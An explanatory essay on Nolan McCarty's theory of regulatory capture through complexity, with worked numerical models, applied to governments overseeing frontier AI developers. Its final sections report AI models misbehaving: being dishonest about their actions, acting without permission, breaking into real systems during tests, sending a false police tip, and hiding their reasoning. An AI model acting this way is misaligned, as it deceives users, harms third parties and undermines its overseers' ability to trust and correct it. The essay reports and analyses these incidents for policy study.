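# Nolan McCarty on complexity, capacity and regulatory capture, and what it implies for frontier AI

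## What problem was McCarty trying to explain?

Regulators often need help from the companies they regulate to understand what those companies do. Nolan McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, argues that in a technically complex industry this need alone can tilt policy towards the industry, even when regulators are honest and want to serve the public. McCarty, a political scientist at Princeton, was writing about finance after the crisis of 2007–2009. Applying his argument to governments dealing with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, is an inference from a theory about banks and may not hold.

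The chapter is in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, which Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard edited for Cambridge University Press. The publisher lists the print edition under 2013 and dates the chapter's online publication to 5 June 2014. The book's copyright page gives 2014, so citations use either year.

In 2009, policymakers working on financial reform kept asking scholars how to protect a new agency from the industry it would oversee. The book grew out of those questions, according to *Preventing Capture*, an account by the Tobin Project, the research organisation behind the book. That November, the law professor Steven Croley replied with a memo recommending that the proposed consumer finance agency have an independent director, an autonomous budget, and its own authority to make rules and go to court. Those are sensible defences against political and financial pressure, but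 McCarty took up a weakness they do much less to address, which is that an agency's staff may be unable to follow what a bank is doing unless the bank explains it.

### The choice after the crisis

McCarty begins with three positions in the debate over financial reform. Some reformers wanted to restructure the industry by breaking up large banks, separating commercial from investment banking as the Glass-Steagall laws of the 1930s had done, restricting the products firms could sell and taxing financial transactions. Opponents of intervention thought these measures would choke off innovation and credit. At most, they wanted to relieve taxpayers of the cost of failed firms. A middle group wanted to keep the industry's basic structure and give the agencies more power and capacity to watch for systemic risk (the danger that trouble spreads through the whole system), fraud and predatory lending.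 The middle group largely won, and Congress wrote that group's approach into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

These positions require regulators to know very different things. To enforce a rule that deposit-taking banks may not trade securities, an official mostly needs to know what business a bank is in. If the bank may instead do both, provided it holds enough capital against its losses, the official has to judge how much a portfolio of customised derivatives could lose in a bad year, and the people best placed to judge that are the bank's own employees. Keeping the structure and strengthening the regulators therefore works only as well as the regulators understand the industry.

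The record of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American securities markets, gave some reason for doubt. James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, recounts that before the crisis the SEC let major investment banks calculate their net capital with their own internal models. In exchange, the banks gave the SEC new oversight powers, which it barely used. In 2010 the SEC was trying to decide whether high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell at great speed, was harmful. According to *The Vigilantes*, a chapter of *Crapshoot Investing*, the agency spent months gathering the data and had no computers that could process them, so it had to rely on the exchanges for that too.

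In both episodes the SEC had legal authority but too little capacity, meaning the ability to find out what a policy does and act on the findings. Dodd-Frank did not solve this problem. Judge and Awrey (2024) still count the growing complexity of finance among the "enormous challenges" facing its regulators.

### Why legislatures delegate

A legislature delegates when it lets an agency make policy in its place, and the usual reason is expertise. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, traces this explanation to the sociologist Max Weber and to James Landis, an architect of the New Deal agencies of the 1930s. Members of Congress lack the time and training to value derivatives, and they cannot rewrite a statute each time the market changes, so they hand the job to specialists.

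Delegating to specialists weakens a legislature's control, because the specialists may have aims of their own and a legislature that knows less than its agency will have trouble noticing when the agency pursues them. Giving the agency more discretion makes better use of what it knows but requires the legislature to place more trust in its goals. Political scientists have built many models of this trade-off. According to Tai, a recent review found that the bureaucrat in these models typically has, or can acquire, information that the politician wants.

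But if the agency lacks the information too, the legislature has given up control of policy to an official who must ask the bank for it. Robert Weber (2012), in *Structural Regulation as Antidote to Complexity Capture*, describes the result as a second layer of agents. The public relies on regulators to act for it, and the regulators, unable to learn enough on their own, rely on the industry to inform them. The industry becomes the regulators' agent and has a strong incentive to slant what it tells them.

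One of Weber's examples is the "living will", a plan for winding up a large financial institution in an orderly way if it becomes insolvent. Lawmakers doubted that regulators could devise and impose good plans, so they required the institutions to write their own. This may have been the only practical way to get plans that reflected how the institutions really worked, but it also gave them the first say in how they would be supervised.

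McCarty's later article, *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), starts from the same difficulty, in domains where bureaucrats struggle "to establish autonomous sources of expertise". Autonomy here means independence from the industry in information as well as in staff and goals, so an agency with a protected budget and an honest director can still lack it.

### What counts as capture

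People use the word "capture" loosely, often for any regulation that an industry seems to like. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it more narrowly. An industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it consistently or repeatedly directs that regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture then has three things to show:

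- a defeasible model of the public interest, that is, an account of what good policy would be that is definite enough for evidence or argument to prove it wrong;
- a shift of policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss deliberately set a demanding standard for showing capture, because they thought commentators after the financial crisis were finding it everywhere. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases. Showing that a rule benefits industry is not enough to meet it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that the economist Sam Peltzman observed that the compliance costs of Dodd-Frank led many smaller banks to exit. Large established firms can bear such costs more easily,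 but that does not show that large banks engineered the rules.

Kwak describes a case that illustrates how demanding the tests are. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over credit card late fees. During the litigation the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the main federal supervisor of national banks, proposed a regulation that classed late fees as "interest". Under federal law, Citibank then had to follow only the rules of South Dakota, where it had based its card business because the state's regulation was favourable. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Citibank won.

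Freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee rules looks like capture, but Kwak concedes that one can argue it lowers the cost of credit, in which case the policy may not have departed from the public interest. The agency might also have reached its view just by reading the statute. If so, the industry's intent and action would not explain that view. Kwak thinks much financial deregulation before the crisis is ambiguous in this way, even though the consequences were terrible.

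Carpenter and Moss also separate two degrees of capture. Capture is weak when industry influence reduces the public benefit of regulation but leaves the public better off than with no regulation. It is strong when the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it wholesale. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, put this into a small inequality. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and η (the Greek letter eta, zero or more) the net benefit a policy must deliver to be worth having. Without capture, the policy is worth having if

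B − K ≥ η.

Capture takes away a further amount C, either by lowering benefits or by adding costs. It is strong if

B − K − C < η,

and weak if C is too small to push the policy below the threshold.

Suppose a banking rule brings benefits of 100 and costs 40, in whatever unit one likes, and that the threshold is 10. The rule delivers 60 and is well worth having. If industry lobbying weakens it by 30, it still delivers 30, so the capture is weak: the public has lost half the value of the rule and should still want to keep it. If the lobbying does damage of 70, the rule delivers −10 and the capture is strong. The dividing line falls at C = 50. (With a threshold above zero the algebra is slightly stricter than the verbal definition. Damage of 55 would leave a net benefit of 5 and still count as strong.)

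How far an industry bends a rule doesn't by itself determine whether the rule is still worth having. A rule with benefits of 55 and costs of 40 clears the same threshold by only 5, so a little influence is enough to make it not worth having, while a hugely valuable rule can remain worthwhile despite a lot of influence. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare and that most regulation suffers at most from the weak kind. They base this on their reading of the literature and the book's case studies, and nobody has measured C across agencies. If they are right, repairing an agency will usually make more sense than abolishing it.

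### Rival explanations

The definition doesn't say how an industry gets its way. The best-known answer is from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, though readers have associated the article with the idea ever since. His examples included occupational licensing and state weight limits for trucks. In his account, an industry wants protection from competitors, and politicians can supply it in return for the industry's votes and money. Knowledge plays little part in this exchange. Carpenter and Moss add that industries today probably aim more often to weaken rules that cost them money, which they call corrosive capture.

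Information matters much more in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, by the economists Laffont and Tirole (1988). In their model, Congress depends on an agency for information about a firm. The agency may learn something that Congress cannot see, such as that the firm's costs are lower than it claims, and the firm can reward the agency for keeping quiet. Carpenter and Moss class this among models of implicit bribes. According to the abstract of the version published in 1991, government should respond by reducing what interest groups stand to gain or lose from regulation, so that there is less to collude over.

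Laffont and Tirole's theory is the closest of the older ones to McCarty's, since both turn on a gap in knowledge. Their regulator knows the truth and hides it from Congress, while McCarty's is willing to report the truth but doesn't know it. Measures against collusion, such as stricter rules on gifts and later employment, would do little to help McCarty's regulator. The employment rules might even make matters worse if they were strict enough to keep out people who understood the industry.

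Kwak's own theory, cultural capture, also involves regulators who mean well. They come to share the industry's outlook and sincerely believe that what is good for the industry is good for the public. Kwak identifies three channels: regulators trust people they see as part of their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people in their social networks. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists, so people often worked on both sides during their careers. In 2010, staff setting up the new consumer finance agency visited a large financial institution. During the visit, an employee of the institution's regulator said "No, I'm one of you" to an executive from another office who had assumed the employee was part of the agency's team.

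The evidence for cultural capture is suggestive at best, because regulators always have several possible reasons for their beliefs. Kwak (2016) "completely" concedes this problem of proof in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*. The essay also distinguishes cultural influence from the supply of useful information to agencies, and McCarty is concerned with the latter. A regulator who distrusts bankers and has never met one socially may still need a bank's own figures to write a workable rule.

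Others noticed this too. Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who wrote in 2010 of "information capture", in which interest groups swamp an agency with complex material that the law obliges it to consider. In 2012 Robert Weber wrote of "complexity capture" in finance, which he described as a "soft, hegemonic capture of even virtuous, public-regarding regulators". Weber's idea is very close to McCarty's, but he draws a more radical lesson from it. He argues that if regulators cannot understand the financial system, lawmakers should simplify the parts that matter most, such as payments and savings, instead of asking regulators to keep up. His proposal is close to the restructuring that Congress had passed over in Dodd-Frank.

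McCarty and Weber also mean different things by complexity. For McCarty, a policy area is complex when knowledge of what different policies would do is concentrated in the regulated firms. Weber means systems whose behaviour nobody, including the firms, can reliably predict. Awrey and Judge, in *Eastern Medicine for Western Finance*, likewise write that market actors as well as regulators often have only a fraction of the relevant information. A regulator can in principle hire or train people who know what the firms know, but where nobody has the knowledge, better-informed regulators would still be guessing.

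McCarty's mechanism may not count as capture by the standard of the book in which it appears, which requires intent on the industry's part. A bank that slants its advice to weaken a rule has that intent, but a bank that answers every question honestly does not, even if it benefits because the regulator is afraid to go beyond what it understands. Moss and Carpenter cite the chapter as a warning against diagnosing capture too readily, since policy in a complex field can seem to favour industry while regulators are pursuing the public interest. They add that, on McCarty's analysis, such a result may sometimes be the best available to the public when the alternatives are to ban the activity or leave it unregulated.

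## How does complexity give industry influence over an honest regulator?

McCarty's chapter describes a game between a legislature, an agency and a firm. In the simplest case, the agency is honest and wants what the public wants, while the firm prefers a laxer policy. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency doesn't.

On a complex issue, a regulator may learn what a bank's favoured rule would do and still have little idea what a stricter one would do. Without that difficulty, the regulator's ignorance wouldn't give the bank much influence. Suppose the regulator knows that each extra point of capital makes the bank safer by a fixed amount, and lacks only the starting figure. Once the bank reveals how safe it is with 8 per cent capital, the regulator can work out the effect of 10 or 12 per cent and choose whichever it likes. Callander, in *A Theory of Policy Expertise*,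 which McCarty cites, calls this kind of expertise "invertible", because a single recommendation can turn a layperson into an expert. The paper relaxes the assumption that expertise is invertible. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, praises McCarty for treating complexity as more than the single unknown number that most modellers use.

The legislature can ban the activity, leave it unregulated or put an agency in charge. An agency then has to decide how to get the information it needs. It can rely on "embedded information" (a term from the index to Carpenter and Moss's book), which is in effect what it can pick up from the firm, or it can spend resources on independent information. The firm's information takes few resources to get, but it comes with a policy that suits the firm. If finding out independently takes a lot of resources and guessing is dangerous, the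 agency does better to accept that policy. The firm can therefore get a more favorable policy than it would from a regulator who knew the facts, an advantage called the expertise rent.

### A worked example

The size of the rent depends on how badly the agency would do without the firm. A numerical example, which is not McCarty's, illustrates this.

Outcomes lie on a line. The public wants 0 and the firm wants 3, and each loses the square of the distance from what it wants, so at an outcome of 2 the public loses 4 and the firm loses 1. The firm offers the agency one policy, and the agency can see what outcome it would produce. If the agency refuses, it must set a policy itself, aiming at 0 and missing by an amount it cannot predict. Its expected loss from doing so, V, is larger in more complex fields.

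An honest agency will accept an outcome y as long as y² is no greater than V. The firm therefore offers

y = min(3, √V).

The outcome is 1 at V = 1, 2 at V = 4, and 3 at V = 9, where the firm gets everything it wants.

Up to that point, all the benefit of the firm's knowledge goes to the firm. At V = 4, the agency loses 4 if it accepts and expects to lose 4 if it refuses. The firm loses only 1 under the agreed policy, but expects to lose 13 if the agency acts without the firm's knowledge (9 for the distance between 0 and 3, plus 4 for the uncertainty). The example gives the firm all the bargaining power, and an agency that could negotiate would end up somewhere between 0 and √V.

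With no regulation, the firm would choose 3 and the public would lose 9. Suppose the public would lose 6 from a ban, because the activity does some good. At V = 1 or V = 4, the legislature does better to create an agency than to ban the activity or leave the firm alone, even though at V = 4 the outcome is two-thirds of the way to the firm's ideal. At V = 9, an agency achieves no more than leaving the firm alone, so the legislature should ban the activity. If the loss from a ban were 12 instead, the legislature should leave the firm alone and save the expense of an agency.

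If V is still 9 but the agency has independent staff who could learn the answer at a cost of 4, the firm cannot push the outcome past 2, because the agency would rather pay 4 than accept a larger loss. The agency accepts the firm's offer and never carries out the inquiry. Having the staff available still cuts the public's loss from 9 to 4, though an auditor might conclude that they were a waste of money because they never investigated. Keeping them on call is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 5.

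People from the industry might learn the answer much faster, but they might also want something closer to what the firm wants. This is the trade-off between capacity and autonomy:

| Agency staff, at V = 9 | Outcome they want | Cost of learning the answer | Resulting outcome | Public's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to learn the answer | 0 | – | 3 | 9 |
| Independent | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| From industry, mildly sympathetic | 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
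| From industry, strongly sympathetic | 2 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

With a learning cost of 0.25, the industry recruits hold the firm to half a unit above the outcome they prefer. They serve the public better than the independent staff if that preferred outcome is below 1.5 and worse if it is above. Independent staff with a learning cost of 2.25 would do as well as the mildly sympathetic recruits, and the legislature wouldn't have to worry about the staff's preferences.

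### Why a legislature might choose a sympathetic agency

Wallach reports that strategic considerations about these rents may lead the legislature in McCarty's model to prefer an agency that sympathises with the firm.

In the example, one possible reason is that sympathetic staff may also be knowledgeable. Sympathy by itself only does harm. If the mildly sympathetic recruits had the same learning cost as the independents, they would accept an outcome of 3. Hostility would help, because staff who wanted −1, which is stricter than the public wants, and had a learning cost of 4 would hold the outcome to 1. Sympathy can therefore be useful beyond the knowledge that comes with it only if a hostile agency has some drawback that the example leaves out. The most likely drawback is that firms produce or share less knowledge when they expect the agency to use it against them. McCarty's later article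 is about this problem.

The chapter also has a separate model of "influence capture". The index links it to large expertise rents and to monitoring for influence, and the index entries for bribes and appointments include the page where the model begins. These entries suggest that the firm in this model can try to influence the agency's goals or decisions, as well as profit from the agency's ignorance.

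In the worked example, the two kinds of advantage are partly substitutes. Suppose the agency has no capacity of its own, and the firm could persuade it to want 1 instead of 0. At V = 1, this would move the outcome from 1 to 2, and the firm would gain 3. At V = 4 the firm would gain only 1, and at V = 9 it would gain nothing, because it already has what it wants. An industry that regulators cannot understand may therefore have little need to lobby them, and a clean record on gifts and job offers would be weak evidence that policy was balanced. Building up capacity could also attract lobbying. Once independent staff have brought the outcome down to 2, the firm can again gain by changing what the agency wants.

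Moss and Carpenter point out that a casual analyst might not be able to distinguish capture by complexity from the collusion that Laffont and Tirole described. One proposed defence against collusion is to divide responsibility for an industry among several regulators, so that a firm has to strike a deal with each. But if the problem is a lack of expertise, dividing the regulators may leave each with less capacity and make them all more dependent on the industry. In the example, a split that raised the cost of learning from 4 to 9 would move the outcome from 2 back to 3.

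### When the agency can learn only by watching the firm

In McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, the agency can no longer obtain independent information. It can learn about the effects of policy only by monitoring the firm's self-regulation, meaning the rules and investments the firm uses to limit the harm it causes. The legislature again decides whether to delegate to the agency. The main result is that outcomes favour the firm more as policy becomes more complex.

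A second illustration, again not McCarty's, gives one way to see why. Suppose the firm's own safety rules produce an outcome of 3, and the agency considers tightening them by an amount d. It expects the outcome to fall to 3 − d. But each unit of tightening takes it further from anything it has observed, and the uncertainty adds k to its expected loss. The total is

(3 − d)² + kd,

which is smallest at d = 3 − k/2. The agency therefore stops tightening when the expected outcome reaches k/2. That is 1 when k = 2 and 2 when k = 4. By k = 6 the agency leaves the firm's rules as they are, even though it would much prefer an outcome of 0, because it cannot tell what any change would do.

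A firm that foresaw this would set its own rules at k/2 from the start. The agency would then have no reason to intervene, and the firm would avoid the risk of a clumsy intervention. The firm would regulate itself just enough to keep the agency from intervening, which doesn't take much in a more complex field.

That illustration treats self-regulation as free, but in practice a firm has to spend money on it. McCarty's other result is that the firm invests less when the agency's preferences differ from its own, "for fear that its policy investments will be expropriated". Expropriation here means that the agency uses knowledge the firm paid for to impose policies the firm dislikes.

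Suppose a safety programme costs a firm 5 and is worth 8 to it, perhaps because it prevents expensive accidents. (These numbers are also only an illustration.) By watching the programme, the agency learns which further restrictions would work. An agency with goals close to the firm's would then add restrictions that cost the firm 1. The firm would still gain 2, so it runs the programme. A more demanding agency would add restrictions that cost the firm 4. The firm would lose 1, so it never starts the programme. The demanding agency would have done more with the information, but it never gets the chance, and the public goes without the programme. A legislature that foresaw this might well choose the friendlier agency.

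The threat of regulation can also make a firm behave better. Saglam (2018), in *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information*, simulated a monopolist whose costs were unknown to the legislature. The firm always held down its price under the threat of regulation, and did so more strictly when it was less efficient. This may differ from McCarty's result about investment because a firm can lower its price without building anything that would show a regulator how to go further, whereas a safety programme may show the regulator how. McCarty's result therefore seems most likely to hold where self-regulation is expensive and the agency learns a lot from it.

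### What if nobody knows the answer?

Wallach objects that the results of McCarty's chapter depend on two "highly questionable" assumptions. One is that an agency can accurately determine what a regulation would do if it spends enough. The other is that firms fully understand the social costs of their behaviour.

If the assumption about spending is wrong, the agency's position is worse than McCarty's model implies. In the first example, V = 9 and the agency's staff can investigate at a cost of 4. If they are still unsure enough afterward to expect a further loss of 5, investigating leaves the agency 9 worse off in total, which is no better than guessing, and the firm gets its 3 again. Investigators would restrain the firm only if they could learn enough to make investigating better than guessing. This objection counts more against the hope that money can fix the agency than against the claim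 that the agency depends on the firm. It has less force against the 2017 article, in which the agency cannot buy independent knowledge at any price.

The assumption about firms is doubtful for a different reason. A bank may know its own portfolio in detail but have only a vague idea of what its failure would do to other banks. It may not have tried hard to find out, since others would bear much of the cost. Suppose, at V = 9, that the firm's offer has side effects that the firm cannot predict and that these add 5 to the public's expected loss. An agency that knows this will accept an outcome of at most 2, because 2² + 5 = 9. The tilt towards the firm shrinks from 3 to 2, but the public still expects to lose 9. If the agency instead believes that the firm can predict all the effects of its offer, it will accept 3, and the public can expect to lose 14, compared with 9 if the agency had guessed.

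Wallach is right that the firm's advantage depends on what it really knows. But the public doesn't benefit when the firm knows less than it does in the model, and the public can do very badly if regulators mistake the firm's confidence for knowledge. The SEC may have made this kind of mistake before the financial crisis, when it let investment banks calculate their capital with their own models.

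### Making firms produce the evidence

Some regulators of complex industries seem to avoid this problem. Moss and Carpenter note that McCarty's analysis concerns a certain kind of complexity, and that in American drug regulation the informational benefits of regulation overcome the problem. They warn against assuming that complexity leaves only a choice between a ban and no regulation.

A regulator is in a stronger position when it can refuse a product outright. A company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a new drug, so it runs clinical trials and hands over the results. If it didn't, the agency could keep the drug off the market rather than devise a policy without that information. In the first example, if refusing the firm's product would leave the public worse off by only 1, the firm could never push the outcome past 1, no matter how large V was. The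 agency's position is weaker if the public badly needs the product, because refusal then does more harm.

Tai (2013) explains how a sceptical agency can also improve the evidence. In the model, a company chooses how much research to do, and more research gives a more accurate signal of whether its product is good. If Congress read the trial results itself, the company might produce evidence only just good enough to satisfy Congress, which is likely to feel more pressure than the FDA from people who want new treatments. The FDA can insist on stronger evidence.

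Suppose, for example, that a drug is equally likely to be good or bad, and that Congress values correctly rejecting a bad drug one and a half times as much as correctly approving a good one. Under Tai's formula, Congress will approve the drug on favourable evidence that is at least 60 per cent accurate. An agency that values correct rejection four times as much as correct approval will require 80 per cent. If the company would otherwise have stopped at 60, delegating the decision to the stricter agency produces better evidence and better decisions, even by Congress's own standards. But if the standard is so high that the research costs more than it is worth to the company, the company won't do any.

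The drug industry has some influence over its regulator. By Wallach's account, Carpenter is sympathetic to the view that the FDA's reliance on fees from drug companies has let the industry shape how people think drugs should be regulated, and that this has led to hurried, lax reviews. The approach also requires a test whose results an outsider can check, such as a randomised trial of a drug, and a regulator cannot ask a bank for such a trial of a financial crisis.

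A later model, in Tai's *Regulatory capture and quality* (2016), lets an industry change what officials want. Some of the industry's efforts only win officials over, while others also produce information that makes policy less uncertain. The prospect of winning officials over gives the industry a reason to produce that information, which it would not have if officials couldn't be influenced. Tai finds that the legislature's best choice is an official who is open to the informative kind of influence but starts out more opposed to the industry than the legislature is. On the line in the first example, such an official might start at −1 and end near 0 after the industry had done enough useful research. Tai illustrates the logic with two SEC rulemakings, which is only a weak test.

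In Tai's model, the legislature wants an official who starts out hostile to the industry, while in McCarty's 2017 model it may want a friendly one. The models differ in what a firm gets in return for its information. Tai's officials move towards the industry when it produces useful research, so even an initially hostile official can get information from it. In McCarty's model, an agency whose goals differ from the firm's uses what it learns to impose policies the firm dislikes, so the firm gives it less to learn from.

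## Do frontier AI developers hold the advantage that the model describes?

Nobody seems to have applied McCarty's model to AI, so using it there is an inference. The closest published argument is in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where the policy researcher Dean Ball writes that capture need not be corrupt and is especially likely in complex technical fields, where regulators find it hard not to defer to the firms. Ball cites Laffont and Tirole's model of collusion and Carpenter and Moss's book as a whole, but not McCarty's chapter in it. In a discussion of Stigler, *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) also lists "expertise asymmetries" among the ways capture can happen without corruption.

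The model fits AI only if developers know things about the effects of policy that officials cannot easily find out. The simplest version of the model also requires developers to understand the harm their products do. There is plenty of evidence that developers know more than officials, but much less evidence that they understand the harm.

### What developers find out first

A developer's staff work with its strongest models before outsiders do, and outsiders may never get to use some of them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that mentioned an unreleased "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was using the model heavily for coding, data generation and autonomous tasks, and had no plans to release it. An official could learn from the report that Model 2 existed, but would have had to ask Anthropic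 how it behaved or what a rule on internal use would cost.

Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed it was safe to release them. Mills had talked to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. McCarty treats the firm as a single actor, but companies have employees who disagree with their executives, and some of what those employees know gets out. Such leaks narrow the information gap between firms and regulators a little, though an official who relies on them gets fragments that are hard to check.

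OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much can depend on a company's own tests. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October 2026, but its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The public learned of this on 28 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was dropping the launch (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

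OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and decided that the model fell short of it. To judge whether the standard was high enough, a regulator would have needed the results for both models. Here the company used its private knowledge to be more cautious, at some commercial cost. That is compatible with McCarty's 2017 model, in which a firm regulates itself enough to keep the regulator from intervening, but OpenAI may also not have wanted to sell an unreliable product.

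The people affected by a model's behaviour may not know that a model was involved. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told the model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip, and that an AI model had sent it, only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it among the site's spam, which nobody had forwarded to them.

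Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this kind of incident and several others. Some of the incidents involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic left out the names of the organisations and some of the details, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It had notified each agency and briefed the White House, so federal officials knew more than the public did. But the officials' information came from Anthropic, and so did the published assessment that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

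Developers are also likely to be the first to know which training methods will soon matter. Ball describes how lawmakers wrote thresholds to identify frontier models before developers introduced "reasoning" models, which get much of their ability from a later stage of training. Many of those thresholds would have missed the new models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. If officials had known what the companies were working on, they might have chosen a different measure. Ball also notes that companies update their models almost weekly, so what an official knows about a model can quickly go out of date.

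### What developers do not know

Wallach's objection that firms may not understand the social costs of their behaviour applies strongly to AI. During tests of their hacking skills in 2026, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic did not discover any until late July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models had access by mistake, and neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that built the tests knew.

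Anthropic began to look only because a rival, OpenAI, disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic started reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. When it contacted the organisations, the two it could reach had not noticed the incidents.

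So apparently nobody knew for up to three months. Once Anthropic thought to look, it needed only about a day, because it had the transcripts. A developer can be unaware of what its model has done and still be far better placed than a government to find out. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later searched many more of its records, which raised the count of models that had reached the open internet to four.

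Anthropic's interpretation changed too. In July it thought the incidents were closer to a failure of the test set-up than of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it), although it said one of the models, Mythos 5, had behaved badly enough to need more training. In a September follow-up, it called Claude's actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. Researchers had edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. A regulator who relied on the July account might have focused on the test set-up and paid too little attention to the models.

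Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports a similar case at OpenAI, where researchers found out only later that the company's agents (models that act on their own) had built themselves a message board. Mills's sources also say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misrepresent their reasoning. If so, developers may understand their models less well as the models improve, but that would not make governments any better informed.

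What does this do to the firm's advantage? In the worked example, the agency expected to lose V if it refused the firm's offer and guessed. Suppose V has two parts: g, which the firm's knowledge could remove, and s, which nobody's knowledge could remove. Refusing then costs the agency g + s, and accepting an outcome y costs it y² + s. It accepts as long as y² is no greater than g, so the firm offers

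y = min(3, √g).

The shared ignorance, s, has dropped out. With g = 4 and s = 5, the outcome is 2 and the public expects to lose 9. With g = 4 and s = 20, the outcome is still 2, but the public expects to lose 24. A ban that cost the public 12 would be a mistake when s is 5 and the right choice when s is 20. (This assumes that s is the same whether the agency accepts or refuses. It may be smaller for a policy that the firm has already tried.)

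Developers' influence depends on how much more they know than officials, so their ignorance of their own models is not evidence that they have little influence. That ignorance does mean deferring to them improves safety less than officials may expect.

On some questions, developers may not be better informed than officials. Transcripts can show that a model sent a false tip, but the police are better placed to judge what false tips do to an investigation. Officials can also compare what several developers tell them, whereas McCarty's model has only one firm. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to discover something about its own models, and a regulator could prompt similar checks by asking every company about a problem that one of them had reported. Comparing developers would help less if they had all missed the same problem or all wanted the same lax rule.

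### Does the industry's influence amount to capture?

Having an advantage doesn't prove that developers have used it to tilt policy. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture policy in the United States. The experts worried mainly about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 advocacy, and nine the management of information, the channel closest to the one McCarty describes. These counts reflect the views of a small group and don't measure how much any channel changed any rule.

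In a newer study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, Wagner's term for swamping an agency with complex material.

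This is stronger evidence against the swamping theory than against McCarty's. A developer's advantage comes largely from unpublished information, such as internal test results, and a company with decisive private knowledge might cite nothing. The study's business category also includes many companies that do not develop frontier models, and comments are only one way companies reach officials.

Hadfield and Clark (2023) observe in *Regulatory Markets* that almost all government efforts to regulate AI had turned to technical standards bodies outside government. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so this is partly an industry view, but the paper criticizes relying on industry. It argues that many of the choices are about values and should be made by democratically accountable people. For example, measuring how often GPT-6.1 Astra deceives its users is a technical job, but deciding how much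 deception is acceptable in a product is a value judgment. A regulator that lacks technical expertise may have to leave the measurement to the company, but it can still decide what level is acceptable.

According to Tran and colleagues, Yew and Judge argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies. Others think safety claims lead to too much regulation. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* presents the view that established AI companies often write the rules, because lawmakers lack expertise and ask them for help. In another essay, the institute warns that laws motivated by AI safety carry a big risk of capture. Strict rules could benefit a large developer if smaller rivals found them harder to comply with.

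McCarty's mechanism could also make rules too strict, as it would if the firm in the worked example wanted −3 instead of 3 and the agency was ignorant. But Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, thinks technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which meant giving up a launch of its own, also fits poorly with the idea that companies use safety warnings only to hurt rivals.

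There is also a good case that developers' involvement improves the rules. Ball lists jobs that only a developer could take primary responsibility for, including watching for illicit use and researching how to control its models. City Journal goes further and argues that self-regulation offers the best prospect of sensible AI policy. In McCarty's model, the firm's involvement can improve the policy, although the policy still favours the firm.

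Carpenter and Moss's three tests for capture are hard to apply here. A model of the public interest must include a view of how likely AI is to cause a disaster, and experts disagree widely about that. To show that policy shifted, one must estimate what officials would have done without the industry's influence. Intent is the easiest part to show because companies lobby openly, but it is much harder to prove that the lobbying caused an appreciable part of the shift.

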